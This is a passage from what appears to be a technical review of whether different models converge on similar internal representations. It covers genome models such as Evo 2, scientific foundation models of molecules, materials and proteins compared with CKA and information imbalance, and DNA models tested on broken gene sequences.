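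There is some evidence of copying in biological models. Breslow and colleagues cite Kantroo, Wagner and Machta (2025), who found that these models use earlier tokens in the input to predict later ones, much as an induction circuit does. Copying an earlier output can't explain how Evo 2 flips every bit, because the right answer is never among the examples' outputs. A model could still use an induction-like step to find relevant examples and a different mechanism to apply the rule.

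*Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) reports features inside Evo 2 that correspond to protein structures, the sites where regulatory proteins bind, and the boundaries between the coding and non-coding parts of genes. The model learned these through prediction alone, without labels. This suggests that language models are not the only models that develop recognisable features. It doesn't show that Evo 2 and Qwen3 share any particular feature, and a binding site has no obvious counterpart in English.

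Each bit-string prompt exists in both alphabets, so researchers can use the prompts to compare the two models' internals. They could record both models' activations on thousands of matched prompts, then test whether the models group the prompts by rule in similar ways. Shuffling only among prompts with the same new string and the same right answer would rule out agreement that comes just from the bits. To compare circuits, researchers would also have to change activations in each model and check whether the same steps matter in both.

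### Shared representations of matter

The science models in this subsection are a different kind of control, because many never process language. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some read a molecule as text in SMILES notation, which writes ethanol as CCO. Others take the 3D positions of a molecule's atoms and predict its energy and the forces on the atoms. The set also includes three general language models.

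The main score is a version of CKA that counts only pairs of inputs that are near neighbours in both models. On 50,000 small molecules, models that take text as input and models that use atomic positions agreed more than vision and language models had in the original Platonic study. When given SMILES, the language models matched the models that use atomic positions about as well as the specialised text models did. When given lists of atomic coordinates instead, the language models produced representations that were close to noise.

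This is evidence that different descriptions of the same molecule can lead to similar arrangements. But both descriptions give the number of atoms of each element, so the arrangements could be similar largely because both models group molecules with the same formula. Shuffling only among molecules with the same formula would test whether the similarity also depends on structure.

Edamadaka and colleagues report even stronger agreement between models of protein sequences and models of protein structures, nearly twice the best figure for small molecules. But some of these models aren't independent. ESM3 and ProstT5 each appear twice in the comparison, once with sequences as input and once with structures. Both were trained on sequences and structures, much as CLIP was trained on images and text, so agreement between each model's sequence and structure representations is weak evidence of convergence.

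Among models of materials, those that predicted energy more accurately were also more similar to the best model, UMA Medium. Shared training data could explain this trend, since UMA and many of the other models were trained on OMat24, which also supplied the test data. The trend also appears within groups of models that share an architecture and training data but differ in size. This is better evidence that improvement itself makes models more similar, though each group contains only a few models.

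One comparison shows that a similar geometry can come from training instead of architecture. Some models have rotational symmetry built in, so when a molecule is rotated, their predicted forces rotate with it. The Orb V3 models do not, but one version was trained with a penalty that encourages this behaviour. It aligned strongly with the models with built-in symmetry, while a version trained without the penalty aligned weakly. The two versions also calculate forces differently, so the penalty may not explain all of the difference in alignment.

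### Agreement on unfamiliar inputs

Edamadaka and colleagues then tested the materials models on OMol25, a set of large, complex molecules unlike most of their training data. Nearly all the models predicted energies poorly, yet by some measures their representations became more alike.

One of those measures is information imbalance. For each input, it finds the nearest neighbour in model f, and looks up where that neighbour ranks by distance in model g:

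Δ(f → g) ≈ 2 × (average rank in g) / N

where N is the number of inputs. If the two models are unrelated, the average rank is about N/2 and Δ is 1. If they agree on nearest neighbours, Δ is close to 0. On familiar materials, weak models had high values when compared with each other, so each had apparently learned something different. On the unfamiliar molecules, the values fell for most pairs. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that the models collapse to a similar representation that leaves out important chemical information.

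The CKA-based score instead showed higher agreement on the familiar materials, so whether the models agree more on unfamiliar inputs depends on the measure. On either measure, high similarity can mean that the models miss the same information.

On familiar materials, models with the same training data resembled each other more than models with the same architecture did, but on unfamiliar molecules, architecture mattered more. A study that used only familiar inputs could wrongly conclude that architecture hardly matters on unfamiliar ones too.

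Weak alignment with other models doesn't necessarily mean a model is worse. MACE-OFF predicts the energies of small molecules well but aligns weakly with the other strong models. Edamadaka and colleagues suggest that it has found a solution that works only locally, citing its weaker results on a broader chemistry benchmark. But MACE-OFF was trained on molecules, while most of the models it aligns weakly with were trained on materials, so it may be the only one of them tested on the kind of data it was trained on.

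Genome models also have trouble with unfamiliar inputs. In *Evaluating DNA function understanding in genomic language models using evolutionarily implausible sequences*, Jiang, Liu and Wang (2025) started with artificial DNA sequences that contain everything a cell needs to make a protein. They moved one part, such as the start signal, to a place where the gene could no longer work, and checked whether models gave the broken version a lower probability. Nine of the 12 models caught fewer than half the types of damage in at least one of five datasets. Evo 2 was one of the two that did consistently well, but even its accuracy fell as the original sequence became less like natural DNA.

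Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models match patterns from evolution instead of understanding how genes work. Their test supports the claim about pattern matching more firmly than the claim that the models lack understanding. Genome models learn to estimate how likely a sequence is to occur in nature, so a model may give an unusual sequence a low probability whether or not the gene works. The model could still represent internally whether the gene works, and a linear probe trained to separate working from broken sequences could test this.
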